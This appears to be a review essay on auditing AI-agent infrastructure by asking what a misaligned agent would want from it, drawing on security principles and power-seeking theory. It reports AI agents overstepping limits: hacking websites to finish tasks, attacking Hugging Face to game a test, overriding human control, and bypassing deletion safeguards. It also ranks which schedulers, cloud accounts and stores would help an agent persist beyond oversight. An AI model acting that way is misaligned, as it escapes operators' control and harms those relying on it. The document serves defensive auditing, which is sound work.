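# Evaluating infrastructure by asking what a misaligned AI agent would want from it

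## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that use AI agents give them software tools, online accounts, payment methods and computers. A security review of this equipment normally asks how a human attacker could get in. Some researchers instead suppose that the agent's aims differ from those of the people it works for, and ask how useful each tool or account would be to it. This practice has no agreed name or founding text. Parts of it appear in computer security, AI companies' risk reports, philosophy and studies that measure what agents do.

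A job scheduler is ordinary software that starts programs at set times, such as a script that rebuilds the sales figures at 2 a.m. every day. On many systems the scheduler is a program called cron, and engineers call its entries cron jobs. A reviewer can ask whether the scheduler works, who could break into it, and how it would help an AI agent that wanted something its operator does not.

Testing can show whether a scheduler works. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a scheduler, email accounts and their own virtual machines for a two-week laboratory trial, and found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. The danger of a break-in is also well known. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how intruders use schedulers to run malicious code repeatedly, sometimes under an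 account with higher privileges than their own. It recommends, among other defences, letting only authorised administrators create such tasks.

That defence does not address the remaining question. An agent given the right to schedule jobs along with its work is authorised and passes the check. The scheduler then lets it start again after the operator has closed the session, without a new request from anyone. This describes what the tool allows and does not predict what any agent will do with it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied very rarely used scheduling on their own initiative, even when told to act autonomously. Software faults may partly explain this, though the researchers saw no change after fixing them. In one of their case studies, however, agents answered routine requests by leaving background processes and cron jobs running on the owner's server with no end point,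 which required no hostile aim.

### Agents, operators and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly takes an action and reads the result until it has finished a task. It acts through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or a mailbox. An agent reaches many tools through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Infrastructure means the tools, APIs, accounts, payment systems and computers an agent can use. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and its access. Shapira and colleagues call a person in this position the "owner", who also keeps the authority to change or revoke the agent's permissions.

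An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that its operator and developer did not intend. It is scheming when it also hides this to gain power or avoid correction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, defines scheming more loosely as any covert misalignment, which includes coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files. Words such as "want" and "aim" are shorthand here for the outcomes an agent's behaviour tends towards, and imply nothing about an inner life.

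A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. For the scheduler, an ordinary threat model might feature an outsider with a stolen password. A threat model for a misaligned agent features an agent that has already logged in with its operator's permission. Computer security has always dealt with insiders too. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which engineers still cite for its design principles, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

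### Capability, affordance and permission

Descriptions of what an agent could do with its infrastructure rely mainly on three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, gives the clearest definitions.

A capability is a behaviour that an AI system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings that lets it affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to exercise a capability through an affordance. For email, the capability is being able to correspond with people, the affordance is access to a mail server, and the permissions determine whether the system may only read messages or may also send and delete them. Without access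 to a mail server, a model cannot send email, however well it writes. Stix and colleagues use the example of a social media site to show that a system can have an affordance without a permission, or a permission without an affordance. A system may be able to reach the site and read posts without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, and then it cannot use the permission until it gains access.

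Their other example is access to cloud account creation and credential management, the controls for renting computers online and issuing the keys that give access to them. They point out that an AI system with this affordance could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Unlike a mailbox, this affordance is valuable mostly for the further affordances it brings.

An earlier Apollo Research paper has vocabulary for this. In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, from which the Playbook takes its definition of affordance, divided capabilities by what the surroundings allow:

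- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances whatever. A model in cold storage still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse the web, can find a calculator page.

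In set notation, contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute. Granting a new affordance enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. Reviewers who look only at the contextual set will treat account creation as one more item and miss most of what it provides.

If an agent's permissions are limited only by instructions, a misaligned agent may ignore them. It may publish despite being told not to, for example, but its aims matter much less if its login cannot publish. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues similarly that an agent cannot misuse a credential the operator never issues, however sophisticated its reasoning. The argument is sound if the agent cannot obtain an equivalent credential elsewhere, but the notion of reachable capabilities puts that assumption in doubt.

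None of this vocabulary is standard yet. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with the tools it has, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities, and "affordances" for the system's own components and design. Saltzer and Schroeder used "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access an object, and security engineers still use the word that way. The meaning of "permission" has varied less. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar sense when it lists executing code, starting financial transactions and opening accounts online.

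### The Playbook's framework

Stix and colleagues wrote for policymakers worried about loss of control, a loose term for situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They argue that nobody can yet work out which capabilities and tendencies make a model dangerous and watch for those, though they agree that this would be ideal. Researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require. Even when they agree on one, such as surviving and adapting without human help, they disagree about what it involves, including whether the system must be able to copy itself. Thresholds are also unsettled. At the time, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over its historical rate.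 There was also no accepted way to add up several capabilities that each fell short of a threshold.

Even if an operator doesn't know what a model is inclined to do, they can still list the accounts it has. The Playbook's framework therefore deals with three things outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

Deployment context means the environment together with the use. An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both work in the same environment, but they carry very different risks. The reviewer first decides whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction would do severe damage and that complexity or lack of time would let it spread. Stix and colleagues' initial list of high-stakes contexts includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The reviewer then traces how a failure could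 cascade into connected systems. Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

For each affordance, the reviewer checks whether the task needs it, considers every action it could enable and the harm that could follow, and narrows it through permissions. The reviewer cuts each permission to the minimum and weighs its benefits against the oversight it removes. Permission to run arbitrary code, for example, in practice takes the human out of the loop. For both affordances and permissions, the reviewer also takes into account that a future system could persuade an ill-informed user to grant more. The reviewer repeats the process at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, as when a more capable model replaces the old one.

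One step in an accompanying checklist is to build a threat model of all plausible failures "assuming the existence of a catalyst", meaning misalignment or malfunction. Nobody has to estimate how likely misalignment is before starting, since the step assumes it. This brings the framework close to the question about the scheduler.

Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that manages an email inbox. The proposal gives it access to the mail system, a readable calendar, the internet and the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They remove internet access because answering mail does not require it, and deletion because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They narrow the rest. The assistant could see only a folder that the user fills, or need approval before sending each message. The calendar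 could show busy and free times without details. They leave out attackers who hijack the assistant through instructions hidden in incoming mail, so the example concerns what the system itself might do.

The exercise is useful, but the harms it turns up are mostly leaked files, leaked appointments and downloaded malware, which a merely careless assistant could also cause. Nothing in the procedure would lead a reviewer to notice that a mailbox can receive the confirmation messages many websites require before opening an account. No one could list "every action", and the checklist has no rule for where to begin. The framework also doesn't fully avoid the uncertainty about capabilities, because the reviewer still has to judge what a given model could do with each affordance and how well it could manipulate its users.

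The authors acknowledge two limits to their approach. Narrowing an agent's access makes it less useful, so there will be commercial and strategic pressure to broaden it. More advanced systems may also persuade people to lift the restrictions or find a way around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes pressure on deployers to grant broader access when limits on permissions are costly or slow to develop.

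### Least privilege and what it leaves open

The rule that every permission should be cut to the minimum is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder called it least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. The military's "need to know" rule applies the same idea to people.

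Organisations have mostly settled for an approximation, granting access by role, because no one could reset an employee's permissions for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could in principle read it and compute a new set of permissions each time. However, the permissions an agent needs can change with each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The user's next request, to repair a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Agents also often choose a tool with more privilege than the step requires.

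On a phone, a developer declares what an app may access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent's limits may instead depend on a user who types a request and has no security training. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the limits into several layers: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step justifies using one, what recipient or amount the agent may enter, how much data comes back, and how much authority it may hand to a helper agent. The field has no agreed way to test whether these limits work.

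These are implementation problems, and engineers are working on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents. It calls for developers to tie permissions to the current task, deployers to decide when an agent must ask for permission again, and cloud platforms to provide isolated environments for running the agent.

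Least privilege marks as excess any access the task does not need, but it does not identify which excess is dangerous. No operator removes all excess access, so the order of removal matters. The rule also does not assess the danger of access the task does need. If an agent's job is to refresh the sales figures every night, it needs access to the scheduler, so least privilege allows that access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions that look harmless one at a time can be risky together.

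*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes a method that starts by testing a model on questions drawn from its intended job. The next step is to work out which affordances and permissions the model would need to act on its wrong answers. The operator then removes the ones that the right answer does not require. In the paper's example, an assistant at an intelligence agency must summarise notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst with a lower clearance, and some lines of the notes have no classification marking. Removing two of ten plausible permissions (editing the notes to add markings, and summarising unmarked lines) blocks all three wrong answers and leaves the right one possible.

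This improves on an undirected list, though so far it rests on one simplified question. It also ranks access by a model's mistakes, but a scheming agent might give the right answer in the test and behave differently in deployment. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, as a known failing of such tests, that models may recognise them.

The closest precedent for this practice is Sharkey and colleagues' recommendation that any decision to expand an AI system's affordances be audited. They do not tie the audit to a particular aim of the system, but an auditor can assume one and rank each piece of access by how much it would serve that aim. For example, access to a calendar and permission to open cloud accounts may both exceed what a task needs, and the principle of least privilege treats them alike. But an agent that aims to keep running after its operator has stopped it would have a lot of use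 for the accounts and almost none for the calendar.

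## What a misaligned agent can be expected to want

An auditor who assumes that an agent has aims of its own must still say what it would want, and a hypothetical agent could have almost any aim. The usual way around this is to argue that some means are useful for nearly every end:

- The agent has an aim that reaches beyond its task, so that events after the task ends still bear on it.
- Money, computing power, continued operation and freedom from correction help with most such aims.
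- An auditor can therefore list much of what the agent would want without knowing its aim.

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same instruments.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk transcript, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. That goal doesn't include survival or money, but a robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it would rate any action that lets this happen very poorly. It will therefore resist being switched off, and it will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. *Rational agents have universal drives*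 (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and from keeping its copies far apart so that losing one mattered less.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard statement and defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't infer that a system's aims are decent from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

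Bostrom describes three ways to predict what an advanced agent will do. The first is to trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended. The second, which applies if the agent is a digital copy of a human mind, is to expect it to keep some human motives. The third is to work out which means would serve almost any goal. An auditor who assumes misalignment cannot use the first, and today's agents are not copies of human minds, so only the third remains.

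Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. They correspond fairly well to what an operator gives an agent. For example, a job scheduler helps with self-preservation, and a cloud account provides computing power for better reasoning. Retraining or correcting an agent may change its goals, so the auditor's list includes freedom from correction.

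Several of Bostrom's qualifications matter more to an audit than the thesis itself. His argument for self-preservation applies only if the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. Software can also copy itself exactly, so the survival of any one copy may not matter. An auditor should therefore ask whether anything with the same aim could keep running, which is harder to rule out than the survival of a single process. Resources are worth acquiring only if the agent can turn them into something it can use without giving up too much in the process. Bostrom thinks we can predict the general kinds of things an agent will pursue, but its specific actions may be ones nobody has thought of.

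An agent with a modest goal may still want a lot of resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if using the resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. Even a small downside would eventually make it stop. Operators therefore have reason to look closely at anything the agent can use without metering or a budget.

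### Power as an average over goals

Bostrom's argument is informal, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved similar results mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later reward. An agent with γ close to 1 cares a lot about the distant future.

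Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V\* is the most reward an agent could expect to collect under R starting from state s, and E is the average over all draws. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

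Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, A. The right door leads to a junction, from which the agent can reach B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best one, so the right door is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

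The right door also gives more power. An agent in A has no choices left, and its reward averages 1/2. At the junction it can get the best of three random draws, which averages 3/4. The share of reward functions that favour the right door is also 3/4 here, but it measures something different. If the left door led to two end states, the right door would be optimal for only three fifths of reward functions, while the power of the junction would still be 3/4.

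If A represents being shut down, most reward functions in this example favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. The effect depends on the agent caring about the future. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the reward for A with the reward for the junction, and each is larger under half of the reward functions.

Real rewards are not random, but the theorems do not require them to be. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions on the environment, if one option contains a copy of everything another offers, at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger option as the smaller. In the example, four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind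 the right door.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything. Designers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Even for optimal policies, seeking power is not always the best choice. In one environment the paper describes, one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

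In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a second measure of power for agents of limited ability, based on the policies the agent knows. Options that an agent cannot find add nothing to its power in practice. Anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, for example, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Auditors face the same problem when they judge whether a given model could use a given account.

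Turner later became much more critical of this work. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorems describe agents that maximise reward, but a system trained with rewards does not necessarily maximise it.

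In a review of the same post, John Wentworth criticized the theorems because they also don't cover money or computers in particular. The model treats a state of the world as a single object without parts, so nothing in it can be called a resource. Wentworth suggested thinking of a strategy game, where players constantly build and lose units. Over a long game, mostly just a few resource counts matter, because players need resources to make everything else. An agent that wants to affect anything distant must therefore compete for the same few things nearby. Wentworth offered this as an intuition and did not prove it, but it is more useful to an auditor than the theorems are. It suggests looking for whatever can be converted into many other things and keeps its value, such as a funded cloud account.

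### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that such theorems do not support the conclusion people usually draw from them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: several things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
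- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on the claim that agents would pursue such useful means to a catastrophic degree. He thinks the theorems fall well short of showing this, and show at most that agents would tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down.

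He also attacks the method of counting reward functions. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example with the doors, replacing A with six such states would make nine equally good candidates for the best end state, and the left door would be optimal for two thirds of reward functions. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the six states are much the same and value them alike, but then the number of states no longer shows which door the agent is likely to prefer, and the original argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown also fails. If one accepts the result instead, designers could easily remove the danger by replacing shutdown with Dreamland.

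Another objection, from Thorstad, is that the theorems ignore whatever moral understanding an AI system has and the judgement its designers exercised. Anyone who thinks these will fail has to argue for that separately. By analogy, a person who meets an old lady in the street could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values among these acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

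These are strong objections to using the theorems as a forecast, but an auditor isn't making a forecast. To rank what a set of accounts provides, the auditor needs only Goal Realization, which Thorstad accepts for money. The auditor can assume that the designers will fail without having to show it, just as an engineer designing a sprinkler system assumes a fire. And since the list of wants can rest on what money and computers can do, it does not depend on how many states a diagram contains.

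Thorstad's bank example can even improve the audit. He would not rob a bank, but he does hope to be paid every month. Similarly, an agent with moderate scruples might not break in to get a resource, but might freely use one that its own login already opens. It is therefore worth recording how serious a breach the agent would need to commit to get each useful item.

However, Goal Realization does not address how likely an agent is to pursue anything, so an operator cannot determine from a list of wants how much it is worth spending to keep those things out of reach. That requires evidence about how agents behave.

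*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns Bostrom's five instrumental goals into five kinds of threat, such as a scheduled shutdown or the loss of a tool the agent relies on. It sets each threat in seven industries, making 35 simulated office scenarios. While working through emails and documents, the agent comes across both the threat and an opportunity to do something harmful. The study ran ten models 25 times each on every scenario and used another AI model to mark the results.

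Zhang and colleagues found misaligned behaviour in almost all the model families, but at very different rates. They report a gap of 62 percentage points, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the high end and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero in every condition. The tools were simulated, and a model that recognised the test might have behaved differently outside it. Still, the spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable agent will act on the same wants. It is safer to use the convergence argument to identify what would be useful to an agent than to describe any particular model.

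### Three assumed motives

A misaligned agent need not have an aim beyond its task, though the argument above assumes one. An auditor can assume at least three different motives, and each produces a different list of what the agent would want from the infrastructure.

Long-term power is the motive that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Whatever the agent is ultimately after, it gathers means for later use.

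An agent may instead want a high score from whatever grades its work. Omohundro gave an early example of a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the counter that records its wins. The robot doesn't need to play chess, because it can increase the counter directly. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes a recent case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test.

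The remaining motive is finishing the user's task by any means. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) cites a *New York Times* report about OpenAI systems with the fairly mundane job of collecting data. When they had trouble getting it from websites, they resorted to hacking. OpenAI had not predicted that they would pursue their assigned goal this way.

| Assumed motive | Most useful to the agent | Of little use to it | When the want ends |
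|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term power | Money, computing power, ways to keep running or restart, freedom from correction | Access that converts into nothing else, such as a calendar | No natural end |
| High score from the grader | Answers, the grading program, details of how scoring works, contact with other agents taking the same test | Savings, or running on after the score is final | When the score is final |
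| Finishing the task at any cost | Whatever removes the current obstacle, such as a password, a data source or an approval | Anything unconnected with the task | When the task is done |

The differences affect what an auditor looks at first. A cloud account with a large balance is near the top of the list for an agent seeking long-term power, but a score-seeking agent has little use for it unless extra computing would raise the score. Write access to the folder of test results is a high priority for the score-seeker and a low one for the power-seeker. An operator might even satisfy some of a score-seeker's wants on purpose, since this can be easy to do. No general list exists for an agent bent on finishing its task, so the auditor has to go through the task and ask what would get in the way.

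The lists overlap. An agent that is switched off halfway cannot finish its task or raise its score, so all three motives give it a reason to keep running, though two of them do so only briefly. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, reports that in controlled tests leading models frequently overrode human control when this helped them complete the task. An agent can also have more than one of these motives. A robot that wants its win counter to be as large as possible forever has reason to protect the counter and to gather resources to do so, which makes it a power-seeker as well.

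The most alarming assumption is that a misaligned agent wants long-term power. Thorstad sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith whose premises can serve as a list of prerequisites for this assumption. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also argues that it will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. In his argument, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe.

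An auditor can leave out the last two steps, since an agent could do an operator serious harm without threatening humanity. The other steps give the auditor three conditions to check. The agent must be able to plan and carry out a long series of actions. Its misalignment must not show in ordinary use, or nobody would have deployed it. And power must help it achieve its aim, so Bostrom's condition that the aim extend into the future applies here too. An agent that runs for ten minutes, keeps no memory and leaves nothing behind has little opportunity to act on such an aim, although it could still pass something useful to a later copy of the same model.

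The first of these conditions is now common. Trent notes that agents have tools and memory, plan in several steps, and can often start other agents or persist from one session to the next. There is much less evidence that agents seek long-term power. The incidents that Techdirt, Higgins and Trent describe mostly make sense as attempts to pass a test or finish a job, and none requires a long-term aim as an explanation. The two narrower motives are therefore better supported as assumptions for routine audits. The reason to assume the power motive as well is that there is no clear limit to what an agent with that motive would want, so a mistake about it could do far more harm.

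### The dispute over "rogue"

Some critics reject the idea that agents want anything. After the incidents of summer 2026, many headlines described AI agents as having gone "rogue". Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Higgins goes further, arguing that AI can neither think for itself nor act independently. In his view, OpenAI had not forbidden its agents to hack, so they broke no rule, and calling them rogue lets the company avoid responsibility. Trent argues that a so-called rogue agent is doing exactly what someone told or allowed it to do. He compares it to a satnav told only to reach the airport as fast as possible, which might send the car through a park.

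Parts of this argument are weaker than they seem. Higgins infers that there was no prohibition largely from the wording of a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions a review of the agents' internet access but does not say what the agents had been told. The word "obedience" also fits badly with Trent's own account of agents that override interruptions, because an agent that carries on after a person tells it to stop is obeying one instruction while disobeying another.

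An audit only requires that an agent behave as if motivated, whether or not it really wants anything. This means that the agent tends towards some outcome and finds other routes when one is closed. Critics who object to talk of wants describe the same behaviour. Higgins expects unrestricted agents to attempt their tasks "using whatever means are available", and Trent calls the system "goal-directed and persistent". Trent's remedies include least privilege and testing what agents do when restricted resources become tempting, and an auditor who speaks of wants would recommend much the same.

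Describing a system as if it had motives is useful only if it helps predict what the system will do when something gets in its way. Bostrom warns against treating simple machines as minds, and gives the example of someone who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. Similarly, saying that a cron job "wants" to run at 2 a.m. adds nothing to what we can predict from its schedule. A cron job that fails does not look for another way to rebuild the sales figures, whereas the data-collecting agents did look for another way to get their data.

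Some harm has no motive behind it, even in a loose sense, and an auditor who looks only for what would serve an agent's aims will overlook it. Shapira and colleagues' agents, for example, left background programs running. Zhang and colleagues also found models that acted harmfully with no sign in their reasoning that they had understood the situation.

An agent's behaviour rarely identifies a single motive. An agent that breaks into a server to get a file might be trying to finish a task, raise its score or gather resources for later, and these motives differ mainly in what the agent does next. The auditor has to choose which motive to assume, and past incidents only partly settle that choice.

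Higgins's point about responsibility also holds. Describing an agent as if it had motives may be the best way to predict what it will do with a password, but the operator is still responsible for giving it the password.

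## How an AI agent differs from a human attacker or a disloyal employee

Security reviewers plan mostly against human adversaries. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (Shlegeris, 2025), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how companies guard against outsiders and their own staff in different ways. They restrict outsiders with fixed, automated rules. For example, Facebook must ensure that nothing a user types into a new post gives them access to a stranger's private messages. Engineers need much wider access to do their jobs, so companies rely on other people to check what they do. A colleague reviews new code before it can touch sensitive data, and several engineers may have to approve a sensitive command.

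Attackers can also do harm through an honest agent, either by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email (prompt injection), or by taking over one of its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four allied countries, gives an example of the second method at a company whose purchasing agent has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each step.

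A misaligned agent does harm without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a small case from the news, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

### Four adversaries

The table describes typical cases, and individual attackers and employees vary a lot.

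| | Outside attacker | Disloyal employee | Hijacked honest agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None, or an ordinary user's | What the job requires, often with leftovers from earlier jobs | Whatever the operator granted | Whatever the operator granted |
| Aim | Money, secrets or disruption | Money, a grievance, a cause or a foreign state's orders | The attacker's | Its own: long-term power, a high score or a finished task |
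| Numbers | Many | Few, with separate motives | Every agent that takes in the planted instructions | Possibly every copy of the model |
| Speed | Human, or faster with software | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Legal identity | Has one and hides it | Has one that the employer knows | None, but the attacker has one | None |
| Body | Has one, usually far away | Has one, often on the premises | None, but the attacker has one | None |
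| Fear of punishment | Some, less if abroad | Dismissal or prison | None in the agent, some in the attacker | Uncertain, though the operator can shut it down |

A hijacked agent and a misaligned one start with the same access and work at the same speed, but they are different adversaries because only the hijacked agent has a person behind it. That person has a name, a body and usually a bank account, and can use whatever the agent steals.

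Shlegeris argues that agents working inside AI companies combine the difficulties of defending against disloyal employees and outside attackers. They need broad access, as employees do, and they outnumber the people guarding against them, as outsiders do. Shlegeris is not certain that they will need so much access, and one commenter on the post guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access. Agents may also tolerate tighter limits than people would. Another commenter pointed out that an employee would quit if required to repeat one step a thousand times and ask for permission each time.

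### Why a dull tool can be valuable

A thief who copies a customer database can sell it and spend the money. A misaligned agent has no bank account and no legal name to open one with, so it would need several more steps to turn the same database into something it can use.

Employees who lose their jobs lose their access, but they keep their memories and savings and can still make plans. When an agent stops running, all that remains is what it has stored. A nightly job that restarts it may therefore be more useful to it than the database. So may a shared store, where several programs can save and read files, because the agent can use it as a memory and as a way to reach other agents, as happened in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

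Human intruders also use schedulers, as MITRE's catalogue shows. But a data thief uses a scheduled job to get back to the data, and has little use for the job after copying the data out. The ranking also depends on the motive. The gym assistant, for example, needed only the ability to edit bookings and a waiting list.

Past cases of disloyal employees do not prepare a reviewer well for a misaligned AI agent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists six well-known American insiders, including Edward Snowden and Robert Hanssen. Five had access to classified information. The sixth, Terry Childs, was a network engineer who denied San Francisco control over parts of its own network. A reviewer who learns from such cases what to protect will start with secrets, and may get to the scheduler late or not at all.

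The misaligned agent also runs on the infrastructure under review. A thief can crash a server after copying its data, but an agent with a long-term aim needs the server to stay up, so a reviewer can't count on visible damage as a sign of trouble. "Server" here could mean the computers that run the model or the systems and tools the model can use. One of Shlegeris's readers, who has worked in corporate IT, draws this distinction and notes that running on a machine does not in itself give the model privileged access to it. An operator that rents a model through an API usually controls only the tools, the files and the program that runs the agent's loop. The model runs on the provider's computers, which the operator cannot audit.

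*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no body, so it cannot plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook without human help. It might persuade or hire a person to do these things, so access to people can be more useful to it than to a burglar.

Punishment also works differently for an AI agent. Companies can dismiss a disloyal employee or have them arrested, which limits how many attempts the employee gets. A reader of Shlegeris's post imagined a company with 100 developers, one of whom repeatedly releases insecure code. The company can fire that person and lose 1% of its developers. If the 100 developers are copies of one model, any remedy affects all of them. The prospect of being shut down is also more likely to deter an agent seeking long-term power than one that is about to fail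 its only task and has very little to lose.

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies in an AI company with scheming AI systems, and some of the differences favour the operator. Spies can use their private lives to plan unobserved and meet the people they work for, while a company can control much of what its AI systems see. Catching one spy may reveal nothing about the others, but catching a model scheming once could tell the company a lot about every copy. Other differences favour the AI systems, which take many more actions, making a rare harmful one harder to find, and may have abilities that nobody knows about. Redwood Research finds the argument for expecting spies much stronger than the one for expecting schemers (it suggests 80%, with a question mark, for spies and 25% for schemers), but would be more worried by schemers if they did appear.

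### Personnel security

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, ask how much of organisations' decades of experience with disloyal employees applies to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

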